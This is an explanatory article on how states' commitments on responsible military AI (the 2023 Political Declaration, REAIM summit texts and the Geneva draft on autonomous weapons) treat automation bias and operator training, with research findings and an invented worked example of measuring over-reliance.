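# Responsible military AI commitments, automation bias and operator training

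## Automation bias and the kinds of promise states have made about it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, recognise aircraft and propose targets. A person usually takes the final decision, and governments point to that person when they call the use responsible. Since 2023 dozens of states have endorsed texts on military AI, several of which include a promise to train the people who work with the systems. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) states that this training should reduce automation bias.

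Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of output, more than its reliability warrants. Researchers first studied it in cockpits and industrial control rooms, well before the current generation of AI. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and defines it as an overreliance that leads people to favour automated recommendations over their own judgement, even when more accurate information contradicts the machine. Eleven of those studies dealt with healthcare and only five with national security, so military policy takes the concept largely from research in hospitals and laboratories.

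### What automation bias is not

Algorithmic bias is a fault in the system. An image classifier might, for instance, mislabel people from one region more often than people from another because its training data contained few of them. Automation bias is a fault in how a person uses a system. Steene and Jenks (2023) reprint the Declaration with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the Declaration, which covers unintended bias in military AI in paragraph D and automation bias in paragraph G.

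Automation bias and bias in the system itself can compound each other. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human–AI collaboration, describes how a reviewer who defers to a hiring algorithm that disadvantages minority applicants passes on its bias and may make it worse. Correcting the algorithm would not remove the automation bias, because even an unbiased system makes mistakes, and its operator can still accept them.

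Automation bias is also distinct from trust. Trust is an attitude, and it does not always match reliance, which is behaviour. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti reviewed, radiologists rated an AI's advice as poorer in quality but relied on it anyway. A questionnaire about soldiers' trust in AI is therefore weak evidence of how much they will rely on it. Heavy reliance can also be justified if the system is good. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system where it is reliable and checking or rejecting its output where it is not. Researchers have yet to agree on how to study this, and *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) lists inconsistent definitions and measures among the difficulties.

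The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's good advice in favour of their own judgement. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people, although the ship's AEGIS combat system had identified the aircraft correctly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the crew rejected this output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an earlier brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is more cautious, stating that under extreme stress the crew did not seem to recognise the information at all. On that account, the case looks more like confusion than distrust.

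It is harder to distinguish an operator's bias from an operator's orders. In the 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues count doctrine, training and procedure among the sources of automation bias, and describe how an organisation can build the bias into its routines. Their 2026 paper takes a narrower view. If standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, they argue, the cause lies with the senior leaders who chose the procedure, not with a biased operator. This difference matters for promises of training, because training operators cannot correct an instruction to accept the system's output.

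### Commission and omission errors

One of the two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads to is the commission error, which is acting on a wrong output of the system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries misclassified coalition aircraft as threats. In some of the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents that year, according to the 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues, the battery was in a mode that left the firing decision to a person, and a soldier approved firing on a wrongly identified track (a contact that the radar follows). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice even after viewing all the information they needed to refute it.

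An omission error occurs when an operator misses something because the system did not flag it. These errors leave fewer records, since nobody logs an alarm that did not sound, so the example here is hypothetical. The Drop-Track function in AEGIS removes tracks from the operator's display if they meet preset criteria for false tracks, such as clutter from bad weather. If a small, slow drone met those criteria, the operator would see an empty patch of screen, assume nothing was there, and do nothing.

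### A measure, and an invented example

To say that people rely on a system too much, one has to know how they would have done without it. That suggests a simple measure:

automation bias = error rate when the system's advice is wrong − error rate of the same people without advice

"Advice" here includes the absence of an alert. Lyell and colleagues gave 120 senior medical students nine simulated prescribing tasks, each with one dangerous drug on the list. In some tasks the software gave correct alerts, in some it gave none, and in some it failed by giving no alert for the dangerous drug and falsely flagging a safe one. The students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of tasks without alerts and in 77.8% of tasks where the software failed. They withheld a safe drug in 7.4% of tasks without alerts and in 64.3% of tasks where the software falsely flagged it.

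Once the errors that students made unaided are subtracted, false alarms account for 56.9 percentage points and missing alerts for 28.7, even though omission looks like the bigger problem in the raw figures. Correct alerts cut the missed drugs to 8.3%, so the software that misled the students also helped them a great deal. A simulation with medical students is weak evidence of how often soldiers err, but the same method can be applied to them.

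Few researchers report the bias in this form. Romeo and Conti found that the most common measure is agreement with wrong recommendations, which includes mistakes people would have made anyway. The reported rate also depends on which trials are in the denominator. In the 2026 paper by Kahn and colleagues, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier trials with AI advice, but the rate was 8.3% in a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice.

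An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. A system labels 100 possible targets as military or civilian and gets 90 right. Operator A accepts every label. Operator B catches six of the ten errors but wrongly rejects five correct labels. Operator C distrusts the system, catches eight errors and rejects twenty correct labels. Without the system, each operator would have misjudged three of the ten targets that it got wrong, or 30%.

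| Operator (invented) | Wrong labels accepted | Good labels rejected | Total errors | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepts everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 | 100% − 30% = 70 points |
| B, checks | 4 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 9 | 40% − 30% = 10 points |
| C, distrusts | 2 of 10 | 20 of 90 | 22 | 20% − 30% = −10 points |

B's effort improves the total by one target. C has the least automation bias of the three and by far the worst result, so "less trust" cannot be the aim of training. An operator who overrules the system reduces total errors only by catching more errors than they introduce. This becomes harder as the system improves. If it were right on 99 targets, there would be one error to catch, and rejecting five good labels, as B does, would do net harm. But people also stop checking an accurate system. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the West Point paper cites, found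 more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality.

The totals leave out the different consequences of each kind of error. Accepting a wrong "military" label may kill civilians, while rejecting a correct one may let an enemy launcher survive to fire. A commander could reasonably prefer B to A by a wide margin, or find B's five false rejections intolerable in air defence, where a missed missile kills the people underneath it. The armed force concerned has to decide which errors to tolerate, and it needs both columns of the table to do so.

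The states that endorsed the Political Declaration promise that personnel will "sufficiently understand" what their systems can and cannot do. Operators A, B and C could all pass a written exam by correctly stating that the system is right nine times in ten, but none would know which labels to doubt. Without a measure of understanding, a defence ministry could certify all three as trained. Checking the promise would require a test with planted errors, a record of how each operator performs without the system, and limits on both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

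### Where a person formally decides

A decision-support system analyses data or recommends actions, such as which target to strike, but a person makes the decision. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person operating such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, and not all drones are autonomous, since a remote pilot may make every targeting decision.

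The line between autonomous weapons and other weapons is less firm than the definitions suggest. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The same system can also fall on either side of the line, depending on its setting. Patriot and AEGIS each have one setting in which the system identifies threats and a person fires, and another in which the system fires unless a person stops it.

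Automation bias matters most in the first of those settings, and in decision support generally, because the person's approval is the safeguard there. If the operator accepts whatever appears on the screen, the record will still show a human decision, but nobody will have checked the system's output. The 2024 brief quotes a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. With an autonomous weapon, nobody approves each strike, but the bias can still affect the commander who decides whether to activate the weapon and the supervisor who has a few seconds to halt it.

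The promises differ in scope. Steene and Jenks make clear that the Political Declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. The Geneva talks on new treaty language deal only with autonomous weapons.

### Who is bound, and by what

Summit texts, political declarations and draft treaty language bind nobody in law.

Only concern for their reputation holds governments to a summit text they sign. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) at The Hague in 2023, and its closing statement was not legally binding, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*.

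A political declaration binds the endorsing states by a public pledge to one another. Steene and Jenks stress that the Political Declaration neither adds to nor alters any state's legal obligations. It does list things that endorsing states "will" do, among them implementing the measures and releasing "appropriate information" about their implementation, so outsiders can at least ask for that information.

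Draft treaty language binds a state only after governments adopt it as a treaty and that state joins. Government experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but had not settled its legal nature. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the convention's review conference gave them two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

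A national directive binds one state's officials and soldiers through the chain of command. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, for example, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapon systems before formal development and again before fielding. But a government can rewrite its own rules. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

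A contract clause binds only a supplier and the ministry that buys from it, and either can enforce it. Despite this narrow reach, it has the advantage of being agreed before the system is fielded. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group ARI argues that systems should be certified before a contract is awarded, because fielding a system largely fixes the conditions for meaningful oversight.

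Binding law applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they have made a promise about AI. The fundamental principles of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, bind all states as custom, but the law's main treaties are older than the term "automation bias". The European Union's AI Act does name automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on those systems. The article does not require a reduction in errors, and the Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

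## The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI

The Political Declaration applies to armed forces and names automation bias, but the version the United States launched at The Hague on 16 February 2023 did not yet contain the term. Eight months later, the United States had not announced any endorsing states, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. The note describes the twelve "best practices" in the February text as an international version of principles that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted. The practices were also an alternative to a treaty. The United States opposed the binding rules on autonomous weapons that a clear majority of states in the Geneva talks favoured, and an official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign accused it of trying to undermine the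 effort to adopt them.

### From twelve measures to ten

Palayer and Bruun (2025) explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the United States revised the text because support for it was weak. One of the main changes was to drop a measure on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Some governments had refused to sign because they thought the measure legitimized nuclear weapons.

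Endorsements then came quickly. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 on 1 November 2023. In mid-November, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), the release that accompanied the new version, listed 45 states besides the United States. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, a Pentagon news report of 22 November, gave 47. The endorsers included Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Libya and the Dominican Republic. The count was 54 in March 2024, according to the law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and 58 at the end of December 2024, according to Palayer and Bruun. No later count was found.

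Israel was not on the State Department's list of endorsing states in November 2023. The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, a weak source for a diplomatic record, reports that Israel had still not endorsed the Declaration shortly before the endorsing states met in March 2024, nor had Brazil, China, India, Russia or Saudi Arabia. Four more states endorsed it by December, but Palayer and Bruun do not name them. They do report that Israel declined to join the REAIM summit text that September, which makes a late endorsement of the Declaration less likely but does not rule it out.

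*State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, reproduces the February measures, so readers can compare the two versions.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What trained personnel can do | "make context-informed judgments on their use" | "make appropriate context-informed judgments on the use of those systems" |
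| Automation bias | not mentioned | "mitigate the risk of automation bias" |
| Care | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
| Senior oversight | "all military AI capabilities with high-consequence applications" | the same, without "all" |
| Development records | auditable | "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
| Nuclear weapons | human control and involvement | removed |
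| Exports | states should discuss how the practices apply to exports | removed |

The words on automation bias were therefore added in November 2023. Palayer and Bruun do not discuss the addition, and it is unclear which government proposed it.

The revision also cut the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the paragraph on care. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, offers a likely reason. The phrase is the American counterpart to "meaningful human control", the term preferred by advocates of stricter rules, and governments had argued over the two for a decade. Omitting both made it easier for the text to attract many signatures. West also dates the first 32 endorsements to February 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the silence that lasted until late October. Although the final version is more specific than the first about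 one way in which human judgment fails, it is less specific about how much human judgment there should be.

The removal of the line on exports has received less attention. Operators of a targeting system bought from abroad depend on the seller for much of what they can learn about its faults, and the February text would at least have put that subject on the agenda.

### Paragraph G, phrase by phrase

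The promise to train people is a single sentence, paragraph G, and it leaves defence ministries a good deal to decide.

The training commitment covers "personnel who use or approve the use of military AI capabilities", which Steene and Jenks take to mean operators, commanders or both. Including those who approve makes sense because a commander may see only a proposed target and a recommendation, without the sensor data behind them, and is then less able than the operator to notice a mistake. In the commentary's reading, "military AI capabilities" range from weapons to payroll and promotion software, so the commitment also covers a personnel officer who screens candidates with an algorithm. It doesn't cover engineers and buyers unless they also use the system or approve its use. It is less clear whether it covers an officer who acts on an intelligence summary without knowing that software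 wrote it. That officer relies on the system as much as anyone, but would probably not be counted as a user.

These people must "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The words "those systems" tie the training to the particular product, so a general course on artificial intelligence would not be enough. The Declaration explains what it means by artificial intelligence and autonomy, but it does not define sufficient understanding or automation bias, and it prescribes no exam, number of hours or refresher course. Sufficient understanding can be judged only by the purpose given later in the same sentence, so a person understands enough if they can make the right kind of judgment.

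That judgment concerns "the use of those systems", which most naturally means whether to use a system in the circumstances at hand. Suppose developers trained an image classifier on pictures of desert terrain, and a unit now has to fight in snow-covered towns. A commander who knows what the training pictures showed can switch the classifier off or restrict it to open country. The commander makes this decision once, probably with some time to think. It takes a different skill to doubt a wrong label among several hundred when the system is working within its limits.

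Steene and Jenks describe automation bias as concurring "reflexively or thoughtlessly" with a system's recommendations. This description fits commission errors but not omission errors, where there is no recommendation to concur with. A ministry that based its course on their commentary would teach operators to question alerts, but could easily neglect to teach them to look for problems the system doesn't flag.

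The closing words, "to mitigate the risk of automation bias", are grammatically ambiguous. If they depend on "trained", states should train people to resist automation bias by whatever method works, which might be repeated drills with planted errors. If they depend on "understand", knowledge of the system is itself the remedy, and a ministry that has taught it has met its commitment. "Mitigate" requires little on either reading, since any reduction would count and the text sets no baseline.

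### Understanding as the remedy

Steene and Jenks argue that knowledge reduces the risk of automation bias, writing that "Possessing such understanding will also mitigate the risk". Their commentary is not part of what states endorsed, and they offer no experiment to support the claim. The claim still matters because Steene helped develop the Declaration and because any training programme that consists mainly of briefings and manuals depends on the same assumption.

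Set out as a chain of causes, the premise is:

training → understanding of what the system can and cannot do → less automation bias

An exam can test whether training produces understanding, but testing whether understanding changes behaviour takes an experiment. Researchers would give the same outputs, some of them wrong, to two groups of similar operators, only one of which had learned the system's limits. The premise holds if the informed group shows less automation bias, measured against its own unaided error rate, without rejecting many more correct outputs. It fails if the informed operators can describe the system's weaknesses but still accept its mistakes as often as the other group.

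A good argument in its favour is that nobody can check everything. An operator who knows that a radar classifier confuses two types of aircraft at low altitude can focus on those tracks. Without that knowledge, the operator can only distrust the classifier in general, which leads to mistakes like those of the invented operator C in the previous section, who threw out twenty correct labels.

An operator who knows that a system makes a certain kind of mistake may still miss it when making a decision, especially under time pressure. Paragraph G also requires an understanding of the system's capabilities, and an operator who learns that a system has an excellent record has a reason to check it less. Whether this effect outweighs that of learning the system's limits is unknown until someone measures it. Finally, training can cover only the limits that someone has already discovered.

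The evidence needed to refute the premise depends on how strongly one reads it. Steene and Jenks write that the Declaration's elements reinforce one another and are best considered as a whole. That suggests a modest reading, in which understanding helps as long as testing, care and oversight are also in place. A ministry that uses only a training course to address automation bias relies on a much stronger reading, which the commentary does not support.

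### What the neighbouring paragraphs contribute

Operators can learn a system's limits only if someone has established them, which paragraphs H and I address. Under H, military AI capabilities should have "explicit, well-defined uses". Under I, states should test them rigorously within those uses and throughout their life cycles. Steene and Jenks explain that a vaguer intended use raises the chance of outcomes that nobody intended, while a clearly defined use is easier to test. The test results no longer apply once an operator takes the system outside its defined use.

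In Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state for arms control, described lawyers who were fined after using ChatGPT to produce plausible briefs that cited made-up cases. She gave this as a civilian example of failing to define what a system is for. It illustrates automation bias equally well, because the lawyers could have looked the cases up.

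Paragraph I leaves two gaps that matter for training. It provides for monitoring systems that learn or update continuously, so that their safety features do not degrade, but it does not mention the people who learned to work with an earlier version. A duty to retrain them has to be inferred from paragraph G. Paragraph I also covers the safety, security and effectiveness of the capability, but not how well the capability and its operator perform together. A classifier that gets two labels in a hundred wrong might pass its tests even if the crew accepts both errors every time. West cites the scholar Heather Roff, who connects testing more closely to training by arguing that tests should give decision-makers empirical evidence of reliability and predictability.

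Senior officials could insist on such evidence. Paragraph C gives them oversight of the development and deployment of systems with high-consequence applications, and Steene and Jenks cite the reviews under US Directive 3000.09 as an example. An official could refuse to field a targeting system until its crews had passed a realistic test. Steene and Jenks note that paragraph C does not mention use, which falls under paragraphs B, E and G. Officials therefore have the most leverage before a system is fielded, when there is the least experience of how operators behave with it.

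Paragraph E requires "appropriate care" from the relevant personnel, including those who develop and deploy the systems. West notes that the phrase is not a legal standard in either IHL or international criminal law. In West's reading, it means that commanders and operators make conscious decisions in each case, drawing on the system's function, their training, what they know of the target and its surroundings, and the law. An operator who understands a system's weaknesses, as paragraph G requires, but approves its recommendations without scrutiny fails to exercise appropriate care.

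Care takes time, however, and the Declaration does not address how many recommendations one person may handle or how long they should have for each. If a commander allows ten seconds per target, even a well-trained operator may be unable to exercise any care.

### Meetings, working groups and silence since 2025

Endorsing states promised to release "appropriate information" about their implementation of the Declaration, but the Declaration does not define "appropriate" or set a deadline or format. The promise matters more because the states meet in private. Stewart presented this privacy as an advantage, since governments could discuss their difficulties with one another.

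The first plenary meeting took place near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin counted 161 participants from 60 countries, and Breaking Defense reported that 46 of the governments had endorsed the Declaration and 14 attended as observers. Much of the agenda drew on American practice, including the Pentagon's online toolkit for responsible AI. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, said afterwards that the task was to move from principles to benchmarks and metrics that states could use to show they were following those principles. For paragraph G, states would need a way to show that operators understand their systems.

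The participants set up three working groups for the detailed work:

- Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which dealt with the human side. According to West, its remit was paragraphs E, F and G: care, auditable documentation and training.
- The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which took defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure. A Pentagon official, Madeline Mortelmans, said these were the areas where the Americans felt they had a comparative advantage.
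- Austria led the group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, senior officials and unintended bias.

This was a reasonable way to divide ten measures, but it meant that one group discussed how to train operators while another discussed how to test the systems they would be trained on.

The most substantial document connected with the accountability group is West's paper, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published in September 2024. West wrote it to support Canada's leadership of the group, and Canada's defence department paid for part of the research, but it is an independent paper, not the group's output. West concludes that commanders need predictability, training and discipline before they can rely on an AI system for which they are legally liable, and recommends that Canada develop new doctrine or adapt its existing doctrine. In the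 parts of the paper that deal with the Declaration's wording, West does not propose a measure of automation bias.

A search found no publications by the accountability group itself. Palayer and Bruun base their account of the group on a side event at the United Nations in October 2024. They describe its task but mention no results and no national reports on implementation. A ministry may have released such a report unnoticed, but there is no sign of regular reporting.

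Breaking Defense had reported plans for a second plenary in 2025, but a search for that meeting also found nothing. This fits Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, written in early February 2026, which says the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. Just Security is the only source to say so outright, but other US decisions also suggest it. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, arguing that the resolution could lead to centralised global control over the technology. DiNanno (2026), a senior State Department official, told the Senate that the department had merged the arms control bureau that published the Declaration into a new one. In February 2026 the United States declined to endorse the outcome of the third REAIM summit, as Dawn's *US, China opt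 out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported.

None of these accounts mentions a formal withdrawal by the United States or any other government, so the endorsements appear to stand. However, the forum in which governments could ask one another about them has lapsed. Some governments have raised the subject elsewhere. *Canada's Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the Canadian government's 2025 submission to the United Nations, expresses hope that future resolutions will go further on automation bias and operators' overreliance on AI. It does not mention the Declaration or the working group on training that Canada had led.

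## The REAIM summit texts and the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons

Two other sets of talks have produced language on how military personnel should use AI. The REAIM summits cover all military AI, and their closing texts are open to companies and universities as well as governments. The government experts who meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) deal only with autonomous weapons, but their draft could one day become law. The convention dates from 1980 and already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews notes.

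### Reliance in The Hague, trust in Seoul

The REAIM Call to Action dates from the February 2023 summit in The Hague, where the United States also launched the first version of the Political Declaration. Paragraph 13 begins, much as the Declaration does, with personnel who "sufficiently understand" their systems. It then calls for research and training on how users interact with AI systems and on users' "reliance" on them.

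That makes reliance a subject of training. A course on reliance covers how operators use a classifier, such as how often they accept a label without looking at the image, rather than the classifier's limits. The American text launched at the same summit had no equivalent. The call for research also suggests that the drafters did not assume anyone knew which training would work.

The stated purpose, "to avoid an undesirable effect", is vague enough to cover approving a wrong target, missing a threat that the system did not flag, and rejecting good advice. This breadth has some merit, since a course aimed only at overreliance could produce more operators as distrustful as the invented operator C. But a ministry cannot test whether its course has worked until it decides which effect it wants to avoid.

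Paragraph 12 of the Call to Action calls for human oversight "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The Declaration has nothing comparable. The Call to Action sets no limit on how many recommendations one person may handle, but an official who wanted such a limit could cite paragraph 12. The Call to Action is weaker on commanders, because paragraph 13 covers personnel "who utilise AI", whereas paragraph G of the Declaration also covers those who approve its use.

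Under paragraph 9(f) of the Blueprint for Action, which REAIM (2024) produced in Seoul, relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs" of military AI. The word "reliance" does not appear in the Blueprint.

The Blueprint's requirement that operators "adequately" trust a system's outputs is odd. It could be a demand on engineers to make outputs that deserve trust, and the next sentence, on improving explainability and traceability, supports that reading. As a training aim it is risky, because a ministry could meet it by raising soldiers' confidence in a system that is wrong one time in ten. "Adequately" may be meant to limit trust to what the system's record justifies, but the Blueprint does not explain the word. The paragraph also covers only outputs, so it does not address the operator who misses a drone because the system failed to flag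 it.

In one respect, 9(f) is more demanding than paragraph G. An operator who can trace a label back to its sensor data may discover that the label is wrong, which is not possible just from knowing that the system is right nine times in ten. Tracing takes time, though, and the Blueprint does not repeat the earlier reference to time constraints.

Paragraph 10 includes training programmes in a long list of measures, along with testing protocols and cyber security. It commits the endorsing states only to "further discussions" on developing these measures, not to providing training.

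### A training phase before operational use

The REAIM Pathways to Action, from the A Coruña summit of February 2026, is much more specific. Under paragraph 13, personnel who operate military AI and "those in the chain of command" should receive training and education so that they understand what the systems can and cannot do. This should include "a structured training and familiarisation phase before operational use". The text now clearly covers commanders, and it is the first REAIM text to specify when training should happen.

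Paragraph 13 does not specify what crews should do during that phase. If they spend it watching the system perform well, they may become more inclined to accept its mistakes, as the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests. Instructors could instead plant errors to find out which operators stop checking. The term "familiarisation" could cover either approach. The paragraph also does not provide for retraining after a software update, although under paragraph 14 states would update their risk assessments as systems evolve.

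Paragraph 13 also calls for relevant personnel to take an active part in developing and testing the systems. Operators who see a system fail in trials could learn about faults that a manual may omit, and engineers who watch operators at work could see where they stop checking.

Paragraph 12 states that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It lists training and fatigue among the factors that determine how far people should be involved. Including fatigue is sensible, because a course completed months earlier may not help an officer at the end of a long shift. But the paragraph does not specify what should change when a crew is tired. A commander could cite it to justify either giving the crew fewer recommendations to handle or letting the software take over more of the work.

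In paragraph 27, participants invite industry to address "design challenges around human-machine interaction and user interfaces". This moves some of the burden from operators to interface designers. An interface could require operators to open the image before they approve a label. Defence ministries can do more than invite, because they are the customers. Paragraph 15 calls for testing requirements in procurement, and a ministry could use them to make a supplier demonstrate that crews catch planted errors when using its interface. That would go beyond the text. All these recommendations, including those that begin with "Ensure", follow an opening clause that merely invites stakeholders to act "as applicable".

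### What the absence of "automation bias" does and does not show

None of the three REAIM texts contains the term "automation bias". All three mention bias, but mainly as a fault in the technology. The Call to Action refers to biases in data, the Blueprint to "data, algorithmic and other biases", and the Pathways to "unintended biases" among the challenges of making systems reliable. "Other biases" could include those of the operator, but the phrase appears in passages about malfunctions and unintended consequences.

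The Call to Action dealt with reliance about nine months before the Declaration named automation bias, so the omission does not show that the participants overlooked the problem. The later drafters very likely knew the term, since the Blueprint lists the Declaration among related initiatives, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea endorsed both the Declaration and the 2026 text. The drafters may have wanted plain words for a mixed audience, or disliked a term that seems to blame soldiers. No drafting history has come to light that would show why they left it out.

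Omitting the term "automation bias" makes it harder to check whether training works. Researchers have studied the bias in experiments and have a way to measure it. A member of parliament could ask how much a training course had reduced it, and the ministry would have to give a figure or admit that it had none. If asked whether crews "understand" their systems, the ministry could more easily answer with a list of who attended training. Still, using the term guarantees little, since paragraph G uses it without setting any measure.

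### Fewer endorsements for a more specific text

Around 60 states endorsed the outcomes of the first two summits, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed the Pathways when the summit closed on 5 February 2026. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's running list of endorsements, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had reached 45 states by early July, about a quarter fewer than at the earlier summits.

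The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list. Neither are Poland and the three Baltic states, although most other NATO members are. The Reuters report also states that China did not endorse the earlier texts, but it describes both as a single "blueprint for action". Only the Seoul text has that title, so the claim about China is less reliable for the Hague text.

Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly explained its decision. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible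 restrictions but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not.

Afina's explanation fits the history of the Declaration, which gained most of its endorsements after the United States removed contested measures. The training phase is one of the more concrete additions in the Pathways, but there is no evidence that it deterred any government.

### Training and automation bias as separate measures in Geneva

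The Geneva experts have worked since 2024 from a single draft known as the rolling text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, takes its name from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Its fourth part, Box IV, lists measures for states to take before deployment and, as applicable, throughout a weapon's life. Three of them bear on the operator:

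- Paragraph 4 is about ensuring that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. The means are testing, including realistic simulations, and "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" for operators and the chain of command.
- Paragraph 5 is about unintended bias, including bias in data sets.
- Paragraph 6 reads, in full: "Implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias."

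Paragraph G of the Declaration treats training and understanding as the way to reduce automation bias. Under the December draft, a state that had trained every operator would have acted on paragraph 4 but would still need to address paragraph 6. It could do so with more training, a limit on how many weapons one person supervises, or a second person who checks the decision to activate. The draft lists no such measures, so a state could also do very little. However, the draft does not rely on the Declaration's untested assumption that people who know a system's faults will catch its mistakes.

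Box V, on accountability, also covers training. To reduce the risk of unintended engagements, states should provide understandable interfaces, guidance, and training in both the guidance and the weapons' limits "in the anticipated circumstances of their use". These would be reasonable remedies for automation bias, although the draft does not describe them that way.

Nobody approves each target of an autonomous weapon, so automation bias can arise only when someone activates or supervises the weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement the campaign coalition delivered in March 2026, welcomed paragraph 6 and urged states to discuss at which points in a weapon's use the risk would arise. The paragraph is hard to apply until states have that discussion.

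Stop Killer Robots also wanted the measures in Box IV to become legal duties. Under the draft, states "should" take them "in addition to their legal obligations". The coalition also doubted the value of testing, arguing that realistic simulations could indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons would behave. If that is right, training will also be incomplete, because instructors cannot teach limits that testing failed to find.

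The wording on bias had already changed by December. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, records that "prevent and mitigate" replaced "detect, correct or mitigate". The new version is more ambitious because it adds prevention, but it drops "detect", the only verb that implied measurement. A state cannot know whether it has prevented bias unless it measures how often its crews accept wrong outputs.

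### How the draft changed in 2026

States spent much of the March session arguing about human control. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. During the week, the number of states willing to begin negotiations on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70. The provisions on training drew less disagreement. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the paragraph on interfaces, guidance and training.

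UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the later versions: another rolling text in June, a draft final report on 7 July, and a paper of additional suggestions from the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the July draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the requirements on testing and predictability and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It did not mention training or automation bias. The ICRC's priority was to limit the weapons themselves, and such limits would not depend on how alert the operator was. By contrast, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, asked states to keep the references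 to preventing and mitigating bias.

On 2 September, states debated the bias provisions, then paragraphs 41 and 42 of the chair's paper. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript with no official status, records the debate. Mozambique wanted to retain both paragraphs, and Spain accepted them as drafted. Ukraine wanted to replace "should" with "must", arguing that mitigating bias is one of the precautions states have to take in attack or defence. The duty to take precautions applies to attacks with any weapon, not only the autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva. If that duty already includes reducing automation bias, states must also reduce it where a person approves targets that a decision-support system proposes.

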